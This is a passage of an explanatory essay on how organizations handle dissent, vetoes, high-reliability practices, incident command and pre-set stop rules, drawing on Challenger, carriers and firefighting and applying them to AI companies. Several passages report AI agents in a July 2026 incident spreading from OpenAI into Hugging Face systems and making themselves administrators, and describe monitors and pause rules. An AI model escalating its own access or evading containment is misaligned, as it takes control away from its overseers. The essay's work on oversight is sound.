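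Her explanation is the normalization of deviance. After a flight, NASA engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, so the decision became a precedent. When worse damage turned up, they compared it with what they had already accepted and raised the limit again. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and Boisjoly himself had agreed before that night that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

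The warning signs were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes some as mixed, because a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one, and others as weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage happened so often that it seemed routine. Senior reviewers and safety staff could not easily correct this impression because they relied on the same engineers' analyses, in ever shorter summaries.

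Vaughan describes the call as heated and adversarial, which is hard to reconcile with groupthink. In her account, the objection was overruled because everyone, including the objectors, accepted that an engineering argument needs numbers and that managers decide. If she is right, a better-run meeting would have helped less than groupthink theory implies, because participants would still have judged the danger by a standard that had been loosening for years. Somebody also needed to compare the damage with the original design, which allowed no O-ring erosion.

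Vaughan's account has weaknesses. When she showed Boisjoly her draft, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because the culture that supposedly determined the outcome had also produced him and Thompson, who fought it. The same booster engineers had once won a two-month launch delay, so objections could succeed. Her account, like Turner's incubation theory, also comes from studying disasters, but the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most of those that NASA came to accept never killed anyone.

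She does correct the popular story by pointing out that some of the engineers on the call favoured the launch. Fifteen working engineers took part, but the commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed it. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking up for the launch, which suggests that those who supported it kept quiet. People who stay silent may support a decision or doubt it, so a leader shouldn't read much into their silence.

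NASA made much the same mistake in January 2003, when insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The tank was supposed to shed no debris, but according to the accident board (CAIB), debris had damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had kept flying. Spaceflight Now reproduces the board's finding that engineers and a manager made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and that NASA missed at least eight other chances to discover the damage. Senior managers turned the requests down or let them lapse, partly because nobody could show that the pictures were essential, which was hard to do without them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The board's chairman told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting another agency's offer of images, though Furniss reports that nobody knew whether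 the images would have changed the outcome. Fox News' *Space program pioneers testify in shuttle probe* reports Vaughan's testimony that in both accidents top managers had disregarded engineers' hunches for lack of hard data.

### Assigning someone to disagree

The best-known remedy, which Janis recommended, is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues the assigned side regardless of what he or she believes. The Catholic Church appointed one in 1587 to argue against proposed saints. A related method, dialectical inquiry, also requires the opponents to propose their own plan.

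In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the two methods with ordinary discussion, using groups of business students working on a company's strategy. In the ordinary groups, members talked until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the other half criticised it until the two halves could agree on a revised version. In the dialectical groups, the second half built a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two halves debated which assumptions to keep. Expert judges rated the recommendations from both methods above those from ordinary discussion. But members of the ordinary groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result.

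*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers who worked on strategic planning, which is about as close to real leaders as this research gets. Both methods again led to better decisions but lower acceptance, and groups that had practised needed less time. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers an explanation. Groups using either method made better recommendations than their average member would have made alone, but groups that just sought consensus did not.

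Results differ on which method is better. The 1986 experiment found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions, but the 1989 experiment with managers found no difference. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a planning task, and devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry did better and was more satisfying. The difference is probably small or depends on the task. Dialectical inquiry seems a more natural choice when there are already two serious options, such as shutting a model down and isolating it.

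Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research mixed overall.

Either method needs at least one written proposal, a rebuttal and a revision, which probably take an hour or more. A company has that much time once it has paused the activity, but not while an attack is under way. Lower acceptance of the decision also matters, because people may have to carry it out that night.

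The most serious problem is that the role can become a ritual. George Ball, who had served on Kennedy's ExComm, later argued against escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had listened, while the war went on as before.

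### People who mean it

Ball believed what he was saying. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has tested whether it matters if listeners think a dissenter is sincere. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, and everyone chose a low one. They didn't know that every message they received was scripted. In some groups, one member appeared to favour high compensation. In others, the same arguments appeared to come from a member whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

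People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts defending the position they already held. Nemeth argues that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), made the two conditions as similar as possible. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each person listed as many solutions as possible. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had faced any devil's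 advocate. Even an advocate known to believe the argument was less effective, because someone had assigned the role.

These experiments did not closely resemble a crisis meeting. Participants read scripted messages alone behind a partition, and the researchers counted thoughts and solutions without testing whether anyone reached a better decision. The apparent conflict with Schweiger's results may come from differences in set-up. Schweiger's devil's advocates made up half the group, and the group could not finish until they were satisfied, whereas Nemeth used a single devil's advocate whom everyone could ignore. In a 2002 experiment with employees and managers, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement reduced bias in groups' search for information more than a devil's advocate did. Real dissent is probably better than assigned dissent, which is probably better than none.

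A sincere dissenter needs little preparation, so the method takes almost no time, but it creates friction. Research on teams finds that disagreement about the work easily turns personal, and De Dreu and Weingart warn that its benefits break down quickly as conflict intensifies. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996), a study of real top management teams, found that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on how well the team accepted them. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, note that four decades of research on disagreement over strategy have produced no consistent findings. Most of that research concerns slow decisions in ordinary times.

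A leader also cannot order people to disagree sincerely, and on some questions nobody in the room will disagree. But the leader can find out who has already objected and invite that person. One dissenter may be enough. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. A single challenger frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

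OpenAI's plan to have someone from another team write a dissenting report on each training run falls between assigned and sincere dissent, because the company assigns the job but the reviewer can still reach a sincere conclusion. The plan would probably work better if the company chose reviewers who already had doubts and asked them to say how worried they really were.

### Premortems

In a premortem, the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has already failed. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, then they read out their reasons in turn, and the group changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, popularised the exercise. It takes perhaps half an hour, and it makes doubts easier to voice because everyone has been asked to find fault.

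A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they were told to treat it as certain. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future made little difference. Supporters often say that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at identifying its causes, a figure that goes back to this study, but the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct.

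Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and had them evaluate it using different methods. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as they often do, but the study did not show that the lower confidence was more accurate, and neither experiment tested executives in an emergency.

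A premortem would have done little for Thiokol, because its managers already knew how the joint might fail and the argument was about how likely that was. The exercise is more useful when leaders haven't thought about how a plan could go wrong, as when OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July 2026. The choice of plan can also bias the exercise. A group that imagines only a disastrous restart will lean towards staying shut down, so it should also spend a few minutes imagining that the shutdown was the mistake.

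### Writing first, and the leader speaking last

If everyone writes down a view before the discussion, nobody can adjust it to fit what the boss has just said. In the nominal group technique, members write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote privately. In a 1973 laboratory study by David Gustafson and colleagues, groups estimated odds most accurately when members wrote down a figure, talked, and then wrote down a second one. There is less evidence on how the nominal group technique compares with organised argument. Chanin (1983), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*, compared the technique with a dialectical method and could find no earlier experiment that had done so.

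Writing takes about five minutes, so it is practical even in a fast-moving incident. Its value depends on the question. A secret ballot on what to do would not have helped the three leaders in the earlier example, because all of them would have written "restart". They should instead write down the strongest fact *against* the option they prefer and estimate the chance of serious harm. If the estimates are 1%, 2% and 30%, the leader should ask the person who wrote 30% to speak first rather than rely on the average of 11%. It also helps to tell the group who is the expert on what. Collins reports that this made members more likely to share information that only they had.

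Leaders who speak last give up only the chance to steer the discussion. Most of the evidence for speaking last is indirect and comes from experiments on directive leaders, but in a 1991 field experiment, Anderson and Balzer found that groups proposed more solutions when their leaders held back their opinions. In the Thiokol case, the powerful people spoke early. Before the engineers' managers had conferred, Hardy said he was appalled, and Mason opened the private discussion by calling for a management decision.

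Speaking last doesn't work if everyone already knows what the leader wants, as they usually do in a company with a public launch date. The way the leader asks for objections then matters more. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed after Thiokol had announced its final position, so an engineer would have had to contradict his own vice president in front of the customer. If, before the announcement, Reinartz had asked each engineer by name whether to launch, they could have objected just by answering his question.

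### Multiple advocacy

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system for presidents that relies on real disagreement among advisers. Each serious option gets a committed advocate, and the president hears the advocates argue before choosing. A neutral official, whom George called the custodian, keeps the debate fair. The custodian finds someone to speak for an option that has no supporters, gets information to the weaker side, and tells the president when the debate is breaking down.

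George set demanding conditions. The advocates need roughly equal influence, information and skill in argument, the president has to take part, and there must be enough time for a real debate. These conditions make his method the slowest of these, and it needs preparation before a crisis. Nobody appears to have tested the full system in an experiment, and the evidence comes only from histories of real presidents. John Burke and Fred Greenstein compared Eisenhower's decision to stay out of the war in Indochina in 1954 with Johnson's decision to send large forces to Vietnam in 1965, and found that Eisenhower's advisers had a more open and orderly debate. But the two presidents also differed in experience and faced different wars.

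In an AI company, the most likely failure is unequal information. The team that built a model knows far more about it than anyone who wants to stop it, and will usually win an argument about details. A custodian could give the other side access to the logs and an engineer to help read them. The custodian should have no stake in the launch. Reinartz, who asked for final comments on the Challenger call, was also responsible for getting the shuttle's boosters ready to fly.

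### Giving one person a veto

With all these methods, the leader can listen and then carry on. A single-member veto prevents this by letting any one member stop the activity or block a restart. Proposals that OpenAI published in September 2026 would give each of several senior reviewers such a veto over a training run.

One argument for vetoes comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, refused to agree to the launch or talked the captain out of it. But the survivors' recollections differ, and a single case can't show how often a veto does more good than harm.

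Simple arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose five reviewers judge a run independently, and each has a 50% chance of objecting if the run is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. The formula for the chance that someone in a meeting mentions a fact also gives the chance that at least one reviewer objects.

| Objections needed to stop the run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
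|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 23% |
| Two | 81% | 2% |
| Three (a majority) | 50% | 0.1% |

On these invented figures, a majority vote lets through half of the dangerous runs. A single veto catches nearly all of them but also halts almost a quarter of the safe ones. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, a single veto is better than requiring two objections only if the chance of danger is above about 1.3%. A veto catches fewer dangers than the table suggests when the reviewers all read the same report, because their judgments are then not independent.

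Poland's old parliament is the standard warning about how vetoes can cause paralysis. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Factions and foreign powers paid deputies to use this veto, and for much of the eighteenth century the parliament passed almost no laws. At a company, a likelier problem than bribery is that executives tire of a reviewer who keeps saying no and find a more agreeable one. There seem to be no experiments on executives using vetoes in an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to let one person stop the work for a day and require a second person's agreement to extend the stop. No one should be able to veto a decision to stop, since one person could then keep a dangerous model running.

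Thiokol in effect had a veto over Challenger's launch. Hardy had said that he would not launch against the company's advice, and for about two hours Thiokol advised against launching. But its managers could withdraw the veto in private, without the agreement of the engineers whose evidence had prompted it. The veto might have held if the managers had first had to ask Boisjoly and Thompson, with NASA listening, whether anything they had heard in the previous half hour had answered their objection.

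## What high-reliability organizations do

The lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier can stop all flying without asking anyone, and must do so on seeing a serious danger. Superiors don't penalise a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had no such power. Carriers are the best-known example of a high-reliability organization, one that runs hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Researchers have described in detail how these organizations work, but have found it much harder to show which of their habits prevent accidents.

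### How authority moves

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, research on high-reliability organizations began in 1984 at the University of California, Berkeley. Political scientist Todd La Porte, psychologist Karlene Roberts and physicist Gene Rochlin wanted to know why some organizations that seemed bound to have disasters hardly ever had them. They chose to study the Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

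*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on research aboard two aircraft carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. The researchers found flight operations much more collegial than the formal orders and salutes they had expected. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by arguing in person and by telephone, and asked a superior to decide only when they could not agree.

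Landings on an aircraft carrier show how the crew catches mistakes. An aircraft stops by hooking a cable, and separate teams must set four machines to suit its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings are called out and repeated. Experienced listeners react at once to anything that departs from the routine, even though they don't follow every word. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong setting.

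La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how authority changes with the pace of work. In quiet periods people follow rank and standard procedure, but when work speeds up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. At a busy air traffic control centre, for example, colleagues gather behind a controller whose screen is filling up and point out possible conflicts, often as questions. The supervisor acts as one of these helpers. When the traffic thins out, the others leave and the supervisor is in charge again. In emergencies that people can foresee, such as a fire on deck, everyone takes a role they have practised.

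Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that when others have the authority to decide, senior managers monitor the decisions and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. In an AI company, an engineer who understands the test environment might run the first hours of a response while being monitored by the chief executive, who would then take back the decisions about disclosure and release.

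Officers can give way like this partly because their rank is secure. Rochlin and colleagues say the formal hierarchy helps the informal system run smoothly, since stable rules govern promotion and officers benefit when the whole unit does well. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. Managers at AI companies who compete for chips and launch dates may find it harder to defer to one another.

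Weick and Roberts argued in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993) that reliability on aircraft carriers comes from how people connect their actions. Each person pictures how their job fits with everyone else's and adjusts their work accordingly. Weick, an organizational psychologist, also recalled that the people who avoided accidents never got into anything without first making sure they had a way out. For an AI company, that would mean knowing how to stop a run, and every copy of the model in it, before starting.

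### Five principles

*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) turned this research into five principles meant to keep small errors from growing into disasters. The practices below come from that paper and the carrier fieldwork. The equivalents for AI companies are untested suggestions.

| Principle | A practice | An equivalent for an AI company's leaders |
|---|---|---|
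| Preoccupation with failure: treat any lapse as a possible sign of wider trouble | Officers commended a sailor for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft | Publicly thank an employee whose false alarm halted an expensive run |
| Reluctance to simplify: distrust the first explanation | Staff double-check a colleague's analysis and keep rival explanations open | Ask a security engineer and an alignment researcher to explain the same incident separately |
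| Sensitivity to operations: know what is happening now | Many people listen in on each landing | Keep a live list of where every model is running and which safeguards are off |
| Commitment to resilience: be able to recover from surprises | Experts form a temporary group around a problem and disband when it passes | Let the person running the response take specialists off any other project |
| Deference to expertise: let the person who knows most decide | A junior sailor can halt flying | Let the engineer who knows the affected system order its isolation |

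Weick and colleagues originally called the fifth principle "underspecification of structures", meaning that the organization deliberately leaves open who will make some decisions. The principle works only if junior people feel able to act on what they notice.

The first principle implies that counting reports can mislead as a measure of safety. The paper cites a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their staff could talk about them openly. An executive therefore has reason to worry about a team that never reports anything odd, and a rise in reports after a reform may mean that the reform is working.

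Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) illustrates the principles with a failure. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico set fire to grassland to clear fuel that could feed a larger fire. The man in charge had rated the burn's complexity low to moderate, using a scale that somebody had wrongly posted online. On the correct scale it would have been moderate to high, and he was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. At 3 a.m., with only six people left to hold a surprisingly active fire, he asked for twenty more. The dispatcher said the request had to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The fresh crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire had escaped. High winds eventually drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

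The man on the mountain knew the most about the fire but could not get the people he needed. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting an on-call engineer declare an emergency at night but not letting them wake anyone up. The case can't prove that the principles would have saved the town, because Weick and Sutcliffe chose it knowing how it ended, and the firefighters' later plan had been working for two days when the wind changed.

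### One commander and a structure that grows

Firefighters have a formal system for transferring authority, called incident command. Californian fire services developed it in the 1970s, after a summer of fires too large for any one of them to fight. Ansell and Keller (2014) explain how it works in *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*. The senior officer who arrives first becomes the incident commander. The heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance report to the commander, as do three officers responsible for safety, public information and contact with other agencies. A more experienced officer may take over later, but there is only one commander at a time.

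The structure grows as people arrive. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, who studied a fire department's use of the system in 2001, describe a California wildfire that lasted 13 days. Within three minutes of the first call, about 65 people were on their way with seven engine companies, two helicopters and a bulldozer. Within 80 minutes, there were more than 950.

Bigley and Roberts studied how such a bureaucratic system could be so flexible. They found that commanders add or remove parts of the structure as the fire changes, move people between roles and let an expert take over a decision without changing anyone's rank. If a plan is failing, the commander can pull everyone back and start again. Crews may also improvise within limits, and officers work hard to maintain a shared understanding of the fire, especially when one hands over to another. Because the study covered only one department,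 it explains how incident command can work but doesn't show that departments using it lose fewer buildings or lives.

AI companies could build on the versions of this system that software engineers already use for outages. The chief executive is probably the wrong commander, because someone has to deal with the board, the government and the affected companies, and a commander on the phone with officials can't also keep track of which servers are still running.

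In 2009, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to use incident command against a new strain of flu without knowing how severe the virus was or who was most at risk. Firefighters, who also use the system, usually know what kind of threat they face. One public health official asked Ansell and Keller, "Are we firemen now?" Ansell and Keller concluded that the CDC made the system work by adapting it to its main job, which was producing reliable knowledge quickly. An AI company's position is much closer to the CDC's than to a fire department's, because its staff must contain a model while they find out what it can do. A company could put one person in charge of containment and another in charge of the investigation, with both reporting to the commander. Ansell and Keller had researchers inside the CDC during the response, but they studied only that agency and couldn't compare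 it with a similar one that didn't use the system.

Incident command seemingly failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but Moynihan notes in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that none of the official reviews blamed the basic idea. An earlier comparison of disasters, which Ansell and Keller cite, found that a single command is more likely to form when responders have trained in the system and the emergency has clear boundaries. AI incidents may not have clear boundaries. In July 2026, the models had crossed from OpenAI's systems into Hugging Face's before either company understood what was happening, and neither could have commanded the other's staff.

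### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not make the danger clear to him. The engines stopped and the plane crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded to accidents like this one with crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges, junior crew to state concerns plainly, and everyone to share the work.

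The training clearly changes how people think and behave. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts in 2001 and found that trainees liked it, generally learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, with a medium effect on knowledge. Neither team could establish that the training reduced accidents. Crashes are too rare to compare one airline's record before and after the training, and aircraft, cockpit warnings and air traffic control all improved over the same years.

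Hospitals have enough bad outcomes for researchers to measure whether training reduces them. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 American veterans' hospitals whose surgical teams had received similar training with 34 whose teams had not yet received it. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. But the study was not randomised, and the hospitals that trained first may have been improving anyway. In an earlier trial, Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned the maternity units of 15 hospitals to receive training or not, and found no significant effect on harm to mothers and babies. Trained teams did begin emergency caesareans sooner, about 21 minutes after the decision to operate, compared with 33 minutes for untrained teams.

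Those 12 minutes are encouraging for a company that must carry out a shutdown quickly, although this was one significant result among several measures. Training executives and on-call staff to challenge one another is reasonable because it is cheap and changes behaviour. But staff saying they feel freer to speak is not enough to show that a company has become safer.

### The case against

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that good organization could not prevent every serious accident. He developed this argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some systems, parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or understand at the time. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes the next, a serious accident will happen sooner or later. Perrow called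 such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it is rare.

He also saw a dilemma for managers. People on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organization cannot fully have both. Supporters of high-reliability theory answer that it can, by centralizing its goals and safety culture and leaving decisions to the people closest to the work, according to the summary in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021). Weick and colleagues add that alert staff understand a complex system better and can interrupt it, which loosens the coupling.

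In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to test the two theories on American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-disasters, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the case had seemed to count against Perrow's theory. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, thinking war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

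Some of the safeguards created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that commanders could tell whether a sudden silence from the base meant an attack. In 1968 a bomber on this mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If one of the bombs had gone off, it could have destroyed the radar and looked very much like an attack. An AI company that adds monitoring tools with broad access to its systems should ask what a model could do with that access.

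La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how certain organizations perform so well and had never said that the right practices guarantee safety. That seems fair, but it leaves open how much risk remains, and the near misses don't settle that either. Readers will disagree about whether the Wisconsin episode shows an organization whose people caught the error in time or one that was lucky an officer had a car.

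A more damaging complaint is that researchers picked organizations with excellent safety records and listed what they had in common, without checking whether less safe organizations did the same things. Roberts concedes that most of the research still works this way, and that researchers don't agree on a definition of a high-reliability organization. She also tells a story, probably apocryphal, about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. Some habits of highly reliable organizations may be equally useless.

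The researchers also studied parts of organizations, so a good record in one part may be weak evidence about the rest. The *Enterprise*, with its excellent landing record, ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the fieldwork. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that the literature has oversimplified the obstacles to following its advice.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools and distinguish reliability from safety. A system can cause harm even when every part does what its designers specified. They also argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves remarked that controllers stay well within the limits of what is possible. If this argument is right, an AI company might gain more from isolating its models properly than from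 making its staff more alert.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organizations change over time. An organization starts with procedures that work. As years pass without an accident, people find quicker ways to do the job, and practice drifts away from the written rules. Then an unusual event requires everyone to work closely together again, and they can't. High-reliability theory describes the organization before the drift, and Perrow's theory describes it afterwards. This account is plausible and close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. But it makes high-reliability theory hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any organization that has an accident had already stopped being highly reliable.

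### How well this fits an AI company

Carriers repeat known operations, up to several hundred landings a day, so a listener can tell at once when something is out of place. Nobody has an equally clear idea of how a new model normally behaves. Repetition also makes a good record informative. If an activity has gone well *n* times in a row, the highest probability of disaster that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which

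(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

*p* is about 1 in 83,000 for the 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise*, and about 14% for an AI company that has restarted 20 halted runs without harm. The 14% is optimistic because the formula assumes that every run carries the same risk, and the next model may be more capable than the last.

But carriers also had to adapt to new technology, including the jets, angled decks and landing systems that the Navy introduced after 1946. Rochlin and colleagues report that no books explained how to fit these into existing routines, so crews learned on the job. According to Flight Safety Australia, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The fleet and the amount of flying also changed, so better organization doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the carriers that impressed the Berkeley group had decades of accidents behind them. An AI company can't plan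 to become reliable in the same way if one of its early accidents might be irreparable.

AI researchers took up these ideas when the systems were much weaker. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales had used at 15 public events. It correctly flagged 234 people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm could cope, but an officer with a body camera facing an armed suspect could not. The same test would be hard for a company running hacking agents to pass. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents exchanged far more messages than any on-call team could have read in real time.

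Dietterich also proposed that AI systems should monitor the humans for overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations. The automatic stops that OpenAI has since announced respond only to what the models do. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy predicted that AI components would make systems harder to understand and so cause more normal accidents. That prediction has held up well. But OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators, which contradicts Williams and Yampolskiy's assumption that AI could do harm only with power people had put directly in its control.

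There is little recent work. At a 2024 workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Mark Peters of the research organization Battelle suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI. Cristina Banks of Berkeley warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. OpenAI could reduce this risk in its leaders' performance reviews by also giving credit for early reports. Nobody appears to have studied a leading AI company from the inside the way the Berkeley group studied carriers.

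The practices most likely to carry over to AI companies are those that work even if nobody understands the model, such as letting anyone stop a run without penalty, naming one commander, and keeping track of every copy of the model. Deference to expertise carries over only in part. A company can defer to specialists on isolating a server, but it should not let whichever specialist sounds most certain decide whether to restart a model that has just behaved in a new way.

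Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy as a "can-do" organization, where even carrier crews were visibly reluctant to say they were not ready until the situation was "far into the red zone". When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money, its crew finished training during a difficult exercise. They managed it, but at visibly higher risk to themselves and their equipment.

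## Stop rules and thresholds fixed in advance

When people hate to admit they aren't ready, their organization can adopt a stop rule, which fixes in advance when an activity must halt and who may restart it. AI companies have such rules for alerts during tests. They also have capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards or a pause.

Leaders set stop rules in advance because they expect their judgment to be worse later. By the time a model behaves strangely, a launch date may be close, and the people who understand the danger best may also want to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, a NASA manager complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute. He could not have made that complaint if NASA and Thiokol had agreed on a minimum temperature the summer before, when no launch depended on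 it. But people who write a rule early know less about the danger than those who will apply it, so the rule may stop harmless work or fail to cover the thing that goes wrong.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss *L* if it is. If the probability of real danger is *p*, continuing brings an expected loss of *pL*, while pausing costs *C*. Pausing is cheaper when

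*pL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a day's pause costs $2 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, leaders should pause once the probability of that loss exceeds 1%. They should pause even if they are 98% sure that nothing is wrong. The threshold given earlier for on-call staff, *C* / (*C* + *H*), counts the cost of a stop only if the stop proves needless, but with these figures it is nearly the same, at 0.99%.

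In practice leaders see an alert, not a probability, and most alerts may be false. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 2% of safe ones. Over 1,000 runs it raises on average 0.9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so the probability that any one alert is real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4.3%.

The probability that an alert is real is above 1%, so the company should pause at every alert, even though about 22 in 23 pauses will be needless. The pauses cost about $42 million and prevent $180 million of expected losses. If the monitor flags 10% of safe runs instead, the probability that an alert is real falls to about 0.9%, and the company would spend about $202 million on pauses to prevent the same $180 million. Pausing at every alert would then make sense only with a more accurate monitor or a cheaper way to pause.

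The formula holds only if a pause would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a fraction *e*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*eL*), so a pause that prevents half the loss is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 2%. A pause prevents less if the model has already copied itself elsewhere, or if a competitor is about to cause the same harm.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If only $20 million of the $200 million falls on the company, executives who consider only their own losses will wait until the probability reaches 10%. If a catastrophe could cause unlimited losses, *C* / *L* is practically zero, and the formula would rule out almost any work on a capable model. Leaders then need another basis for deciding how much risk to accept.

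A pause also gives people time to find out whether the danger is real, a benefit the formula doesn't include. This is a reason to pause early and briefly, but not so often that staff start to ignore the alerts.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced in August 2026, does not require anyone to estimate a probability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" in time that the alert is false.

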